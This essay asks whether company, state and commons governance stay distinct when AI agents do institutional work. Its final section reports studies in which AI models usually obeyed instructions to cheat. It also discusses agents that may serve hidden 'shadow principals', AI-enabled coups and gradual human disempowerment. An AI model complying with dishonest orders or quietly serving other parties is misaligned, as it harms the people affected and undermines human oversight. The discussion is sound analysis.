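# Will corporate and political governance stay distinct once AI does most institutional work?

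## What makes governing a company different from governing a country or a commons?

Corporate governance is the set of rules by which a company's owners, directors and managers direct it and hold one another to account. Political governance is the making and enforcing of rules that bind everyone in a territory, and it is democratic when citizens have equal votes. In commons governance, the people who use a shared resource, such as a pasture or an irrigation canal, make the rules, watch one another and punish breaches. In all three, people have so far done the institutional work of deciding, administering, producing, checking and enforcing. Much of that work can now be done by AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools with little supervision. This raises the question of whether the three forms of governance will stay distinct if the same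 kind of system does the work in each.

Suppose AI agents run both a consumer lender and the finance ministry that supervises it. The lender's agents score applicants, set interest rates, chase late payments and prepare the accounts. The ministry's agents license lenders, read those accounts, look for breaches of consumer law and issue fines. Both organisations may even have bought the same model from the same supplier. An engineer comparing their logs would find much the same activity in both.

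Yet the lender and the ministry differ in ways that do not depend on whether people or AI process the files. A borrower who dislikes the lender can take the next loan elsewhere, but the lender cannot choose another ministry without leaving the country. If the borrower stops paying and disputes the debt, the lender has to ask a court for help, whereas the ministry imposes its fine under a statute that the lender never signed. Shareholders, who normally have one vote per share, can vote out the lender's directors. Removing the government that controls the ministry is up to voters, who have one vote each.

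### Members, staff and subjects

An institution involves people in three roles. Members are the people in whose name it acts, staff do its work, and subjects are the people its decisions bind or affect.

In a company, the members, staff and subjects are mostly different people. A lender's members are its shareholders, its staff are its employees, and its subjects include borrowers, suppliers and the employees themselves, who take orders from managers. A founder may both own shares and run the firm, but the corporate form doesn't require this overlap. In a democracy, the members and subjects are largely the same people, since citizens elect the government and then live under its laws, while the staff are a small part of the population. However, children and foreign residents must obey laws on which they usually have no vote. In a commons, all three groups are largely the same people. For example,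 the farmers who share a canal also make the rules for it, clean it and report neighbours who take water out of turn.

Automation in a company replaces people its members hired, while in a commons it removes the members themselves from the work through which they govern.

### The company

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* is the usual American example of company law because so many large companies are incorporated in Delaware.

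Shareholders own what remains after everyone else has been paid. Under the winding-up rule in LegalFix's *Section 281*, creditors are paid first and stockholders get whatever is left. Suppose the lender closes with assets of $100 million and debts of $90 million. The shareholders divide $10 million. If the assets were only $85 million, the shareholders would get nothing, and creditors of equal rank would share the shortfall in proportion to their claims. The shareholders would not have to cover the missing $5 million from their own savings, because limited liability means they can lose only what they put in.

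The common economic argument is that shareholders should hold the votes because they gain or lose from each good or bad decision, while lenders and employees have fixed claims. Under the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. At Bumble, the dating-app company, a share carries ten votes if it belongs to a "principal stockholder" and one vote if it doesn't. According to Laster, the judge in a lawsuit over this arrangement, the only principal stockholders at the time were the founder and the investment firm Blackstone. Votes in a company follow capital or the terms of the charter, and the law allows one person to outvote thousands.

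Shareholders vote mainly for a board, which manages the company or directs those who do. Holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove a director with or without cause. Shareholders cannot run the business themselves. Laster and Zeberkiwicz (2014) quote a 1989 Delaware ruling that "a corporation is not a New England town meeting". The corporate-law textbook at Open Casebook describes shareholders' rights over daily operations as "attenuated".

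People who manage other people's money need some check besides elections, and the law provides one through fiduciary duty, an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, explains that directors owe the company and its stockholders loyalty and care. Loyalty rules out self-dealing and breaking the law to make a profit. Care means informing oneself before deciding. Under the "business judgment rule", courts leave a decision alone, even an unwise one, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted carefully and in good faith. Courts intervene over carelessness only if it amounts to gross negligence, and even then a charter may free directors from personal damages, though never for disloyalty.

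The borrowers are not part of this chain. Their contracts and public law protect them, but they have no vote, and the directors owe them no fiduciary duty merely because the lender's decisions affect them. Outsiders are excluded in the same way even when the stakes are far larger than a loan. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (Gadinis 2026) discusses the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two founders of OpenAI, over how to build powerful AI. Both men argued in terms of charitable purpose, fiduciary obligation and corporate control, and neither took his case to Congress or the public.

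### Why managers need watching

Most of these rules address the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot see or specify everything they do. (An "agent" here is anyone who acts for another, human or not.) The standard treatment, *Theory of the Firm* by the economists Jensen and Meckling (1976), defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and hands over some authority to decide. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. This creates agency costs. The principal spends money on monitoring, and the agent spends money on guarantees of good behaviour, called "bonding". The remaining cost, called the residual loss, comes from divergence that is not worth the expense of removing.

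Jensen and Meckling's central example is a manager who owns the whole firm and sells part of it. While he owns everything, a dollar spent on a grander office costs him a dollar. Once he has sold 5 percent, it costs him 95 cents, so he spends a little more on such things, and the temptation grows as his stake shrinks. They suspect that a bigger problem than lavish offices is that a manager with a small stake has less reason to work at finding profitable new ventures.

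Who pays for this? One might expect the outside investors to. Jensen and Meckling show that under certain assumptions it is the manager. Let α be the fraction he keeps, V* the value of the firm under a sole owner, and V′ its lower value after the sale has changed his behaviour. Buyers who foresee the change will pay only (1 − α)V′ for their fraction. The manager's wealth is that payment plus the value of the shares he kept:

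W = (1 − α)V′ + αV′ = V′

The owner who sells shares bears the whole fall in value, V* − V′. If a firm worth $10 million will be worth $9 million once its owner has sold half, buyers offer $4.5 million for that half instead of $5 million. He ends up with $4.5 million in cash and $4.5 million in shares, a loss of $1 million offset only by his enjoyment of the extra perks. This gives him a reason to invite checks on himself, and it helps explain why firms would publish accounts and hire independent auditors even if no law required it.

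The result depends on buyers guessing right on average. Outside shareholders have no votes in the model, so the only discipline comes from the price people are willing to pay to join. States largely lack this discipline because hardly anyone buys their way into one, and a child born in a badly governed country gets no discount for the bad governance.

Jensen and Meckling find the same problem outside companies, in universities, cooperatives, unions and "governmental authorities and bureaus", and they regard cities and states, like firms, as legal fictions that tie together many contracts. For them, a private company stands out because people can divide the claims to what is left after its other obligations are met, and can generally sell those claims without anyone's permission. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), a retrospective on this work, argues that conflicts of interest cost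 more under some organisational forms than others, so different activities end up in different forms. On this view, the boundaries between forms should move when those costs change, and AI may change the transaction costs of finding partners, bargaining and enforcing agreements.

AI staff might not end the agency costs inside each institution. An AI agent has no use for the air conditioning and thick carpets that Jensen and Meckling list among a manager's temptations, but it may still serve someone other than its user. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) apply the principal-agent framework to AI agents and point to "shadow principals", meaning developers, platform providers or advertisers whose aims may shape an agent's behaviour in ways its user cannot detect. Their essay analyses incentives and does not measure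 how often this happens. If the lender and the ministry both rent their agents from one supplier, that supplier may influence both sides of the inspection, whereas a human bank examiner and loan officer do not normally share such an influence.

### The state

Most people become citizens automatically, through their parents or their birthplace, and others can usually apply after some years of residence. A country's law binds everyone in its territory, citizen or not. In a democracy, votes count equally, however much tax a person pays and however much a decision affects them. A billionaire who owns a majority of a lender's shares controls its board, but has only one vote on the government that supervises it.

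The state also coerces. A company can dismiss an employee or refuse a customer, but it depends on public authority to take someone's property or liberty against their will. Ministries, tax offices and police forces do this routinely, but they could not rely on force alone. The political scientist Margaret Levi, whose work Ostrom (1990) draws on, calls paying taxes "quasi-voluntary". Most people pay without being directly forced, as long as they believe that the ruler keeps his side of the bargain and that other people are paying too. Penalties for evaders give them reason to believe that others are paying.

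Democracies limit what a majority can do because people cannot easily leave and the state can use force. Citizens who lose a vote have to live under the new law, whereas shareholders can sell their shares, so constitutions protect speech, fair trial and the right to campaign for repeal. Courts apply those limits to the government as well as to private parties. If a ministry's agents fine a lender, the lender can ask a judge whether the statute allowed the fine and whether the ministry followed a fair procedure.

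The last difference is in who holds final authority. Jensen and Meckling note in a footnote that the contracts that make up a company depend on courts to settle disputes and on the state's police powers to enforce the rulings. They add that new laws and rulings can change the parties' rights after the contract is made. A company therefore always has a rule-maker above it, while a state, though it has treaties and neighbours, ordinarily has no higher body that can enforce a decision against it within its territory. There is an older argument that large firms are political bodies because managers have power over employees, but its supporters still have to account for this dependence on the state.

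### The commons

Economists long assumed that people who share a pasture will ruin it unless somebody divides it into private plots or a government takes charge. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, collected cases in which neither had happened and the resource had lasted anyway, some of them for many centuries. Her book *Governing the Commons* covers mountain meadows and forests in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The detailed rules differed from place to place. What the lasting systems shared was more general, and she set it out as eight design principles:

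1. Clear boundaries around the resource and around the group that may use it.
2. Limits on use that suit local conditions and match the labour or money each user owes.
3. A say in changing the rules for most of the people who live under them.
4. Monitors who are users themselves or who answer to the users.
5. Penalties that vary with the seriousness and circumstances of the offence.
6. Quick and cheap local ways of settling disputes.
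7. Outside governments that leave the users free to organise.
8. In larger systems, several layers of organisation, one nested inside another.

Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, shows how the parts of commons governance work together. Ostrom took the case from Robert Netting's fieldwork. In 1483 the residents formally set up an association to regulate the high pasture, the forests and the waste land. Outsiders who bought land in the village did not acquire any right to the commons. A rule of 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter, which tied each family's share to the hay it could produce on its own land. The village citizens vote on the statutes. Cattle owners meet every year to settle policy and elect officials, who hire the herdsmen, organise road repairs and fine offenders.

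The wintering rule is easy to enforce. The herdsmen have to count the cows on arrival anyway to decide how much cheese each family will receive, so any cheating is visible. The official in charge of the rule may keep half of the fines he collects, which gives him a reason to check. This is an answer to the principal-agent problem that Jensen and Meckling described.

Even here members and staff do not overlap completely, since the herdsmen are hired. In Valencia the overlap extends to more senior roles. The chief officer of each irrigation canal must own and farm land that the canal waters. These officers meet every Thursday outside the cathedral as a water court, where they hear cases without lawyers and rule on the spot. A farmer who comes before them is judged by other farmers, though the officer from his own canal does not take part in the decision.

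Ostrom called her list of principles "quite speculative" and would not yet say that they were necessary for success. She had chosen these cases because they had survived, and examined failures separately. The populations were also unusually stable, and people expected their grandchildren to farm the same land. AI staff bear most directly on the fourth principle, which concerns monitoring. Its wording would allow a sensor network or an AI agent to do the counting, provided that it was accountable to the users. But Ostrom also argued that users who do the monitoring benefit from it themselves, and that people keep the rules more readily when they can see that their neighbours do. An automated count might or might not give them that reassurance, and experiments with AI agents on shared resources have only begun to address the question.

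### Leaving, complaining and the last word

When an institution serves people badly, they can leave, or they can stay and try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice, and the balance between them differs across companies, countries and commons. A shareholder in a listed company can exit easily but has little voice unless the holding is large. A citizen has a stronger voice, but exit is hard because it means leaving home and finding another state that will admit them, so citizens rely mostly on elections, protest and lawsuits. A herder in Törbel who stops keeping cattle or moves away loses a livelihood, but one who stays has a strong voice at the annual meeting, where everyone knows everyone. A borrower can walk away before signing but has very little exit until the debt is paid.

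The table sets the forms side by side. The last column marks what changes directly when AI agents take over from human staff.

| | Company | Democratic state | Commons | Does automation change it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Holders of shares | Citizens, by birth or after residence | Recognised users of the resource | No |
| How votes are weighted | By share, unless the charter differs | Equally | By local rule, often per person or household | No |
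| How one leaves | By selling the shares | By emigrating | By giving up use, selling the land or moving away | No |
| What the purpose is | Lawful business, normally for profit | Open, and for citizens to argue over | Lasting use of one resource | No |
| Who does the work | Managers and employees | Officials, police, judges | Mostly the users, with some hired help | Yes |
| Who has the last word | The board in business matters, under the state's laws and courts | Voters, legislature and courts under a constitution | The users in local matters, under the state's laws | Not unless someone also transfers authority |

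The table only separates what follows from replacing the staff from what would need a further decision, so the effect behind a single "yes" could still be large. Employees and officials can stall or refuse an order, and replacing them would remove whatever protection that gives to people outside the institution. AI agents may also make it easier to compare lenders, vote shares or follow what a ministry is doing, which would change how well exit and voice work but not who is entitled to them.

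The separation between corporate and political governance depends on what counts as a difference in kind. Here it means a difference in who the members are, what binds them or who has the final say. Differences in size, speed and technique do not count. A lender that decides on loans in two seconds instead of two weeks has changed its technique, as has a ministry that reads every loan contract in the country instead of a sample. If the ministry gave lenders votes in proportion to the fees they paid it, that would be a change in kind, even if its staff stayed the same.

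It is harder to tell who holds authority than who does the work. Delaware law requires each director to be a natural person, but it lets a board delegate much of the work as long as the business is run "under the direction of" the directors. A lender's board that lets AI agents approve every loan has therefore automated the work but kept its authority, since it can withdraw the permission at any time. If the lender's owners arranged matters so that no director or shareholder could overrule or replace the system, they would have transferred authority to it, or to whoever controls it. The same distinction applies to governments and commons. A ministry may let AI agents draft and send its fines without giving up authority, as long as a minister answers for the fines and a court can quash them. A law that made the agents' findings final would transfer authority, as would an arrangement that stopped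 farmers who share a canal from changing the program that opens its gates.

Authority can pass to AI agents without any vote if directors keep their formal powers but approve whatever the agents propose. Delaware expects directors to review what management gives them critically and "not accept it blindly", so such a board would be neglecting its duty of care. But the threshold for liability is gross negligence, and charters can waive personal damages, so an inattentive board faces little legal pressure. Whether authority has stayed with the members depends less on their formal powers than on whether they could still find out what the system had decided, reverse it, and replace the system without needing its cooperation.

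## Were companies and states ever different in kind?

Companies once held powers that people now associate only with states. Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia, and the Crown gave it the power to mint coins, imprison people and make war, according to *Wayward Leviathans* (2019), by the political theorist David Ciepley. *Little Republics* (González-Ricoy, 2021) traces both the Company and the modern republic to the medieval chartered town, which could pass regulations, judge disputes and punish offenders. Its title is a phrase that the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone applied to corporations in general.

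States also borrowed from companies. The Crown chartered the earliest American colonies as corporations, and their charters set up governments and limited their powers. In *Is the U.S. Government a Corporation?* (2017), Ciepley argues that Americans got their idea of a constitution from these charters. The framers kept the form but had the people issue the charter instead of the king. He also argues that constitutional amendment and judicial review began as corporate practices.

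Business corporations also had public purposes for much of their history. A government might want a canal or a trade route but lack the money or the will to provide it, while private investors saw a possible profit but thought the risk too high. To attract them, the government could grant a charter that named the purpose and offered something in return, often a monopoly. According to Ciepley, the terms could be strict. Courts could strike down activities outside the stated purpose, and a company chartered to build a bridge could lose its charter if it never started and ceased to exist once it finished. Adam Smith wanted charters to be rarer still, limited to work that needed more capital than a partnership could raise, that managers could reduce to routine, and that clearly brought unusual public benefits. He thought only banking, insurance, canals and waterworks qualified. Enforcement was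 patchy, and Ciepley does not idealize the period.

American states loosened these terms during the nineteenth century as they competed for incorporation fees. They also stopped granting charters one by one and passed general laws that let anyone incorporate by paying a fee and meeting standard conditions. Followers of Andrew Jackson supported this change to fight corruption and open the privilege to everyone. Companies came to look like ordinary private businesses, though they still needed the state to give them legal existence.

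Even then, companies and states differed in who had final authority, since the Crown granted the Company its powers. Whether they differed in membership is less clear. The Company's members were its investors, and the people it locked up had no vote, but most of Elizabeth I's subjects had no vote either. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson points out in *Private Government* (2017) that it took centuries of struggle to make the state the business of the people it governs. The difference in membership therefore came with democracy and depends on democracy surviving.

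### Managers as rulers

Once states had become democratic, people could ask why companies had not. The state-firm analogy is the argument that firms resemble states closely enough that they should meet some of the same standards. Its best-known form concerns workers:

1. Anyone who can give people orders and punish them for disobeying governs those people.
2. Managers can give workers orders and punish them for disobeying.
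3. A government should answer to the people it governs.
4. Therefore managers should answer to workers.

Anderson defends the first two premises. She asks her readers to imagine a government that assigns almost everyone a superior, can change its orders without notice, searches people's belongings, owns all the productive property, and punishes disobedience mainly with exile. She expects that most Americans would call its subjects unfree, even though most Americans work under such a government, where exile means dismissal. She calls a government "private" when it treats its orders and punishments as none of its subjects' business. The same affairs can be private to one group and public to another, as a club's are to outsiders and members. A company's affairs may likewise be open to its shareholders and closed to its staff.

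Anderson's examples include employers controlling what workers do outside work. In the early twentieth century, the Ford Motor Company sent inspectors into workers' homes and paid its five-dollar daily wage only to those who kept the house clean, avoided drink and took in no boarders. More recently, Penn State University threatened employees with a surcharge of $100 a month if they did not answer a health survey that asked about their marriages and sexual conduct. Most American employers can fire people for any reason that a statute does not forbid. Anderson accepts that few use this power to the full, but she argues that a worker whose freedom depends on the boss's restraint is still under someone else's arbitrary will. Her evidence is mostly American, and she notes that European workers have stronger protection.

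According to the parallel-case argument, as it is usually called, if democracy is justified in the state, it is also justified in the workplace (González-Ricoy 2014, *Firms, States, and Democracy*). The political scientist Robert Dahl took this to its full conclusion in *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (1987), proposing that everyone who works in an enterprise should have exactly one vote in it. The workers, whom he called citizens of the enterprise, could delegate decisions to managers, and in larger firms they would elect a board. Their rights would come from membership, not shares, so a person who left could not sell a vote to an investor.

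The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras would end shareholders' monopoly on control of the firm by making executives answer to two representative bodies, one for workers and one for shareholders, according to Hussain's (2020) review of her book. In *Democratizing the Corporation*, Ferreras (2023) argues that workers invest labour in a firm much as shareholders invest capital, and that only workers are "literally governed" by its rules. She counts customers and neighbours as stakeholders, whom the firm merely affects.

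Anderson supports giving workers a voice but doesn't choose a particular scheme. One of her doubts about worker-run firms is that people with different skills and interests find it hard to agree. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann uses this difficulty to explain why most firms have a single class of owner.

### Contracts, exits and the state above the firm

Some economists deny that managers govern anyone. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer to sell you tuna. Either side can end the relationship, so in their view the boss has no more authority than the shopper. Jensen and Meckling similarly described the firm as a web of contracts.

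Anderson answers that a boss can remove a worker from the firm, but a worker who quits leaves the boss in place. Quitting may also cost the worker more than being fired, since it usually forfeits unemployment insurance. She also replies that a theory of the firm should explain managers' authority, which, in her reading, Alchian and Demsetz deny. Ronald Coase had explained in 1937 why firms exist. If independent contractors had to negotiate every task separately, the bargaining would use up much of the gain, so people accept an open-ended contract that lets a manager move them from one job to another. This second reply is the strongest part of Anderson's case. Coase's argument does justify some authority over work, but none over an employee's politics.

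A better objection is that workers choose their employer and can leave, while most people never chose their country and would find it harder to leave. The philosopher Richard Arneson calls this freedom to leave the most significant difference between states and firms. González-Ricoy grants that changing jobs is usually easier than emigrating, though contracts that forbid working for a competitor, high unemployment and ties to colleagues all make it harder. His main reply is that moving to another town is also fairly easy, yet few people think this means mayors needn't be elected. He argues that a town's authority needs checks because it is ongoing and affects people's basic interests, and that the same is true of an employer's authority.

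One challenge to the comparison with towns is that a town council taxes people and makes local law, backed by the state's force. The case for electing it may therefore rest mainly on those powers, not on how long its authority lasts. Anderson's reply to the exit objection avoids this difficulty by comparing a worker's choice of employer to a right to move freely between the Communist countries of Eastern Europe. Competition for residents might have softened those governments, but it would not have made their subjects free.

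Force seems to separate states from firms more sharply. The libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson observes that a state can send armed men to someone who disobeys, and a firm cannot. González-Ricoy replies that voters should also control decisions that involve no force, such as a public apology or the use of state land. If so, using force is enough to require accountability, but other decisions can require it too. He concedes more on the range of authority, since an employer can forbid a crucifix at work but cannot ban a religion.

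One remaining difference is that the state has authority over every firm. Workers already elect the legislature that could give them seats on company boards, so perhaps they have little reason to complain if it decides not to. González-Ricoy answers that an institution isn't democratic just because it was set up democratically. If voters chose a president for life with unlimited powers, the result would still be a dictatorship.

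Roberto Frega, another critic of the analogy, holds that states set a society's ground rules and goals while firms work within them. Cockburn and Preminger, in *Migration and demos in the democratic firm*, object that this assumes the point in dispute. They cite the East India Company and modern zones where private companies supply the police, though they agree that most firms have nothing like a state's power to coerce.

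These replies establish less than the word "analogy" may suggest. González-Ricoy claims only that there is a reason, which other reasons could outweigh, to give workers civil liberties, fair procedures and managers who answer to them, not that firms are states. The difference in final authority remains, and the dispute is over how far it excuses firms from providing these protections.

Considerations such as efficiency could outweigh the workers' claim. Jensen and Meckling predicted that workers with seats on the board would use up a firm's assets for their own consumption. But Dahl points to Mondragon, a group of worker cooperatives in the Basque Country. Between 1971 and 1979, it invested a share of its value added that was nearly four times the average for industry in its province. Mondragon shows that worker control can coexist with heavy investment, but it may not be typical. It had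 its own bank and trained its own managers, and Dahl thinks that most cooperatives failed because they lacked such support.

### Who would be the citizens of a firm?

If a firm becomes a democracy, someone has to decide who gets a vote. Cockburn and Preminger studied a British firm of more than 600 employees as its founder handed it over to a trust that holds the shares on the employees' behalf, using interviews from about a year before the change, just after it and a year later. Each constituency of around 30 employees elected two representatives to a council, which oversaw the directors and sent two of its members to the board of trustees.

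Direct employees became members automatically, but the firm also depended on many other people. Seasonal workers received representation and a proportional share of the bonus because the staff considered their work central to the firm's identity. Agency workers were mostly not members, partly because some employees doubted that they shared the firm's values, and one senior manager complained about their litter. Drivers ate in the canteen and knew everyone, but another company employed them. Some suppliers relied on the firm for most of their income and had no vote.

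Cockburn and Preminger compare these disputes to arguments over migration and citizenship, and warn that a community with generous rules for its members may have harsh rules for newcomers. They also argue that if most workplaces were democratic, unemployment would partly disenfranchise people. One firm with a strong ethical brand cannot show how others would decide who counts as a member, but it does show that "the workers" is a less clearly defined group than "the citizens", and that in a firm whose members are its workers, anyone who controls hiring has some control over who can vote.

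### What the state grants

Ciepley's case for treating companies as partly public does not begin with the treatment of workers. It begins with the legal entity that the state creates:

1. A company can hold property separately from its investors only because the state recognises it as a legal person.
2. The board's right to control that property comes from the state's charter, not from the shareholders.
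3. When the state grants such powers, the public may attach conditions and expect a benefit in return.
4. Therefore a company is not purely private, and the public may ask more of it than that it keep its contracts.

The first premise is easiest to see when an investor goes bankrupt. If the investor is a partner in an ordinary partnership, personal creditors may be able to reach the partnership's assets. If the investor is a shareholder in the lender, those creditors can take the shares but not the lender's cash. Lawyers call this entity shielding. Shareholders cannot withdraw their portion of the assets either, and have to sell their shares instead. Ciepley argues in *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property* that private contracts alone cannot fully reproduce this arrangement, because it binds creditors who never agreed to it. He supports the second premise by pointing out that the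 charter creates the board, which starts to run the company before it has issued any shares.

Ciepley concludes that shareholders own shares and nothing else, and that even the profits belong to the company until the board pays a dividend. This fits an operating company better than one that is closing, whose shareholders receive whatever is left after creditors are paid. Shareholders can also normally remove directors by majority vote. But Ciepley can accept both points, because his argument is about where a board's authority comes from, not who may choose its members.

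The third premise is more vulnerable. The state also defines marriage and enforces title to land, but few people conclude that marriages or privately owned land are part of the government. If legal creation were enough to make something public, very little would remain private. Ciepley must also show that incorporation is a special advantage, which was clearer when a legislature granted each charter than it is now that anyone can get one for a fee. His argument gives the public good grounds for setting conditions on incorporation but does not settle which ones. He asks, for instance, whether the US Constitution's guarantee of a republican form of government might entitle workers to elect the board. That guarantee applies to the states, so a court would have to interpret it very broadly to cover corporations.

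In *Beyond Public and Private*, Ciepley calls corporations "franchise governments" and proposes giving them their own legal category. The term implies both that companies hold powers from the state and that they use their powers to govern people, though either could be true without the other.

### People with no vote in the company

Borrowers, neighbours and customers have a complaint of their own:

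1. Companies make decisions that seriously affect people outside them.
2. Those people have no vote in the company and often cannot avoid its decisions.
3. Anyone who holds such power over people owes them a say or some other protection.
4. Therefore a company owes outsiders more than their contracts provide.

González-Ricoy notes that even defenders of managerial freedom usually accept regulation where markets fail, as when firms sell defective goods to badly informed customers, release toxic waste or use their market power to charge extortionate interest. Outsiders can also lose influence over the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economic Democracy* describes a worry that economic success brings political power, which then weakens everyone else's political liberties.

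Almost every decision affects somebody, which makes it hard to justify giving a vote to everyone affected. A bakery that opens next door to another may ruin it, but the older bakery has no right to vote on the newcomer's prices. Ferreras's distinction between governing people and affecting them avoids this problem, which may be part of why she draws it. A defender of outsiders can reply that they need protection, though not necessarily votes. Consumer law, courts and public inspectors can provide that protection, as long as the company does not control the lawmakers.

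### The same arguments without employees

All these writers had firms with employees in mind. None of them says, in the writings discussed here, what happens to their arguments when the employees disappear, so any answer is an inference from their work. Suppose the lender dismisses its last loan officer and leaves all the work to AI agents, under a board that the shareholders still elect.

The argument that managers rule workers may rest on sound principles, but it no longer applies to anyone at the lender. The lender gives orders to no employees, so nobody inside it can demand a vote as one of the governed. The people who maintain the data centre still have bosses, but they work for another company.

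Like the workers, the AI agents receive orders, and the lender can switch them off. But an order wrongs its recipient only if the recipient has interests that count morally, and it is unsettled whether any AI system does. If some do, Anderson's argument would be stronger for them than for workers, because the lender could not reply that they are free to quit. Dahl's remedy of one vote per worker still wouldn't suit them, because it makes sense only when workers are separate people. A company can run a thousand copies of an agent for an afternoon, so giving each copy a vote would let whoever paid for the copies buy votes.

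A different problem arises if automation leaves a company with only a few employees. If ten people remained at a lender with two million borrowers, Dahl's rule would give those ten control of the company, which looks more like rule by a small group than democracy. They would also have a motive to keep the group small. Economists had long worried that worker-owners would avoid hiring because each new member reduces the others' share of the earnings. Dahl thought experience had largely answered this worry, but his evidence came from firms that needed people to grow.

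Ferreras expects firms to value workers more for their social and emotional skills as machines take over technical decisions. That forecast about demand for labour may prove true of some firms, but her argument that workers deserve a chamber because they invest their labour does not apply to people whose labour a firm has stopped buying. Cockburn and Preminger's point about unemployment matters more for them, because if votes in the economy come with jobs, people without jobs need some other way to be heard.

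Dahl wanted worker control partly because concentrated wealth gives some citizens far more political influence than others, and that concern still applies. A company that pays no wages may concentrate income further, depending on who owns it and how the state taxes it. But this is a reason to spread ownership or limit the political use of money, and no longer a reason to give the votes to workers in particular.

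The same test has a very different result for a state. If the finance ministry replaces all its officials with AI agents, the case for democracy is just as strong, because the ministry's decisions still govern the same citizens. A firm may lawfully reduce the number of people it commands to zero, but no legitimate state could do that to its population. The debate over the analogy paid little attention to this difference in who the subjects are and how they become subjects, because firms could not run without workers.

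Ciepley's argument about the charter mostly passes the test, since none of its premises is about employees. The automated lender still needs the state to recognise it as an owner, protect its assets from its shareholders' creditors and let it sue a borrower. It may depend on the charter even more than before. Human partners can trade without incorporating because each of them can own property and sign contracts. AI agents ordinarily can't do either in their own name, so they need a legal person to act through. A lender that no longer provides jobs also has to offer some other public benefit if legislators ask what they are getting in return for the charter. The argument does lose part of its comparison with government. Ciepley calls every corporation a little government partly because it makes rules for its own people, and the lender's internal rules now bind only its directors and shareholders.

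Outsiders' complaint still stands in full, and part of the workers' case may now apply to them too. González-Ricoy argued for checks on employers because their authority is continuous, hard to escape and important to people's basic interests. None of these reasons is specific to employment. A family with a thirty-year mortgage deals with its lender for longer than most people keep a job, cannot easily leave and could lose its home. The parallel is incomplete because the lender does not direct the family's working day, and it would weaken if AI agents made refinancing quick and cheap. But where borrowers remain tied to one lender, their position starts to resemble that of the employees Anderson described. The dismissed loan officers are now outsiders too, and must press any claim they have on the company as customers, neighbours or voters.

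## What is lost when the people who carry out orders are replaced?

The loan officers whom the lender dismissed processed loans, but they could also resist orders. If the board had told them to add a hidden fee to the accounts of elderly customers, some would have refused. Others would have delayed, told a journalist, gone on strike or resigned. Officials at the finance ministry have the same options if a minister tells them to fine only the lenders that gave money to the opposition.

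People who carry out orders can get in a leader's way without a vote or a veto. Refusals can leave the leader with too few people to do the work, and delays give others time to object. A leak can bring in a court or an opposition party that would otherwise have known nothing. Strikes and resignations deprive the organisation of work that it may not be able to replace quickly. Officials can also use these methods to stall a lawful reform that voters asked for. This restraint exists in both firms and states, including states without elections. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that running Amazon or invading a country takes the cooperation of a great many people, and that this limits how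 extreme a project can be.

AI staff may be less likely than people to refuse dishonest orders. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI models responded to orders to cheat. People given a blatantly dishonest instruction fully complied only about 25 to 40 percent of the time, according to *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The AI models usually complied. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the models' compliance but seldom eliminated it.

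The people giving the orders also behaved differently when they delegated to a machine. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that about 5 percent cheated when they did the task themselves, but more than 80 percent did when they could set a goal for a machine and leave the means to it. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are all now old, and newer models may refuse more often. Cheating in an experiment is also very different from defrauding borrowers.

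### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the same concern to whole societies. They are not describing a sudden takeover by AI. They think people could lose influence bit by bit, as AI systems replace them in one role after another. By "alignment" they mean the degree to which a system, whether an AI model or an economy, gives people what they want. They make six claims:

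1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them doing so: deliberate human action, such as voting, and their reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If they rely on people less, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
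5. The systems influence one another, so trouble in one can spread to the rest.
6. If several drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to survive.

The most important distinction here, in the second claim, is between explicit control and implicit alignment. Explicit control is what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting, boycotting or striking. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work and consent. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

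Most people are both workers and customers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, a café can sell coffee because its customers have money, mostly from wages. The farmer and the barista don't need to care about the customer. If AI does the work instead, wages stop reaching most customers, and businesses have less reason to make what those customers want. Deliberate pressure on companies also weakens, because a strike has little force against a company that can use AI staff, and an industry that people refuse to work in on moral grounds can operate without them.

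This could happen without anyone planning it. A firm that keeps people checking every decision may fall behind rivals that don't, and workers have little reason to train for jobs they expect to disappear. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than today but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. The automated lender is still far from either outcome. It has no staff to keep happy, but it needs households to have incomes because it makes money only if its borrowers can repay. That would change if most of its loans went to other automated businesses.

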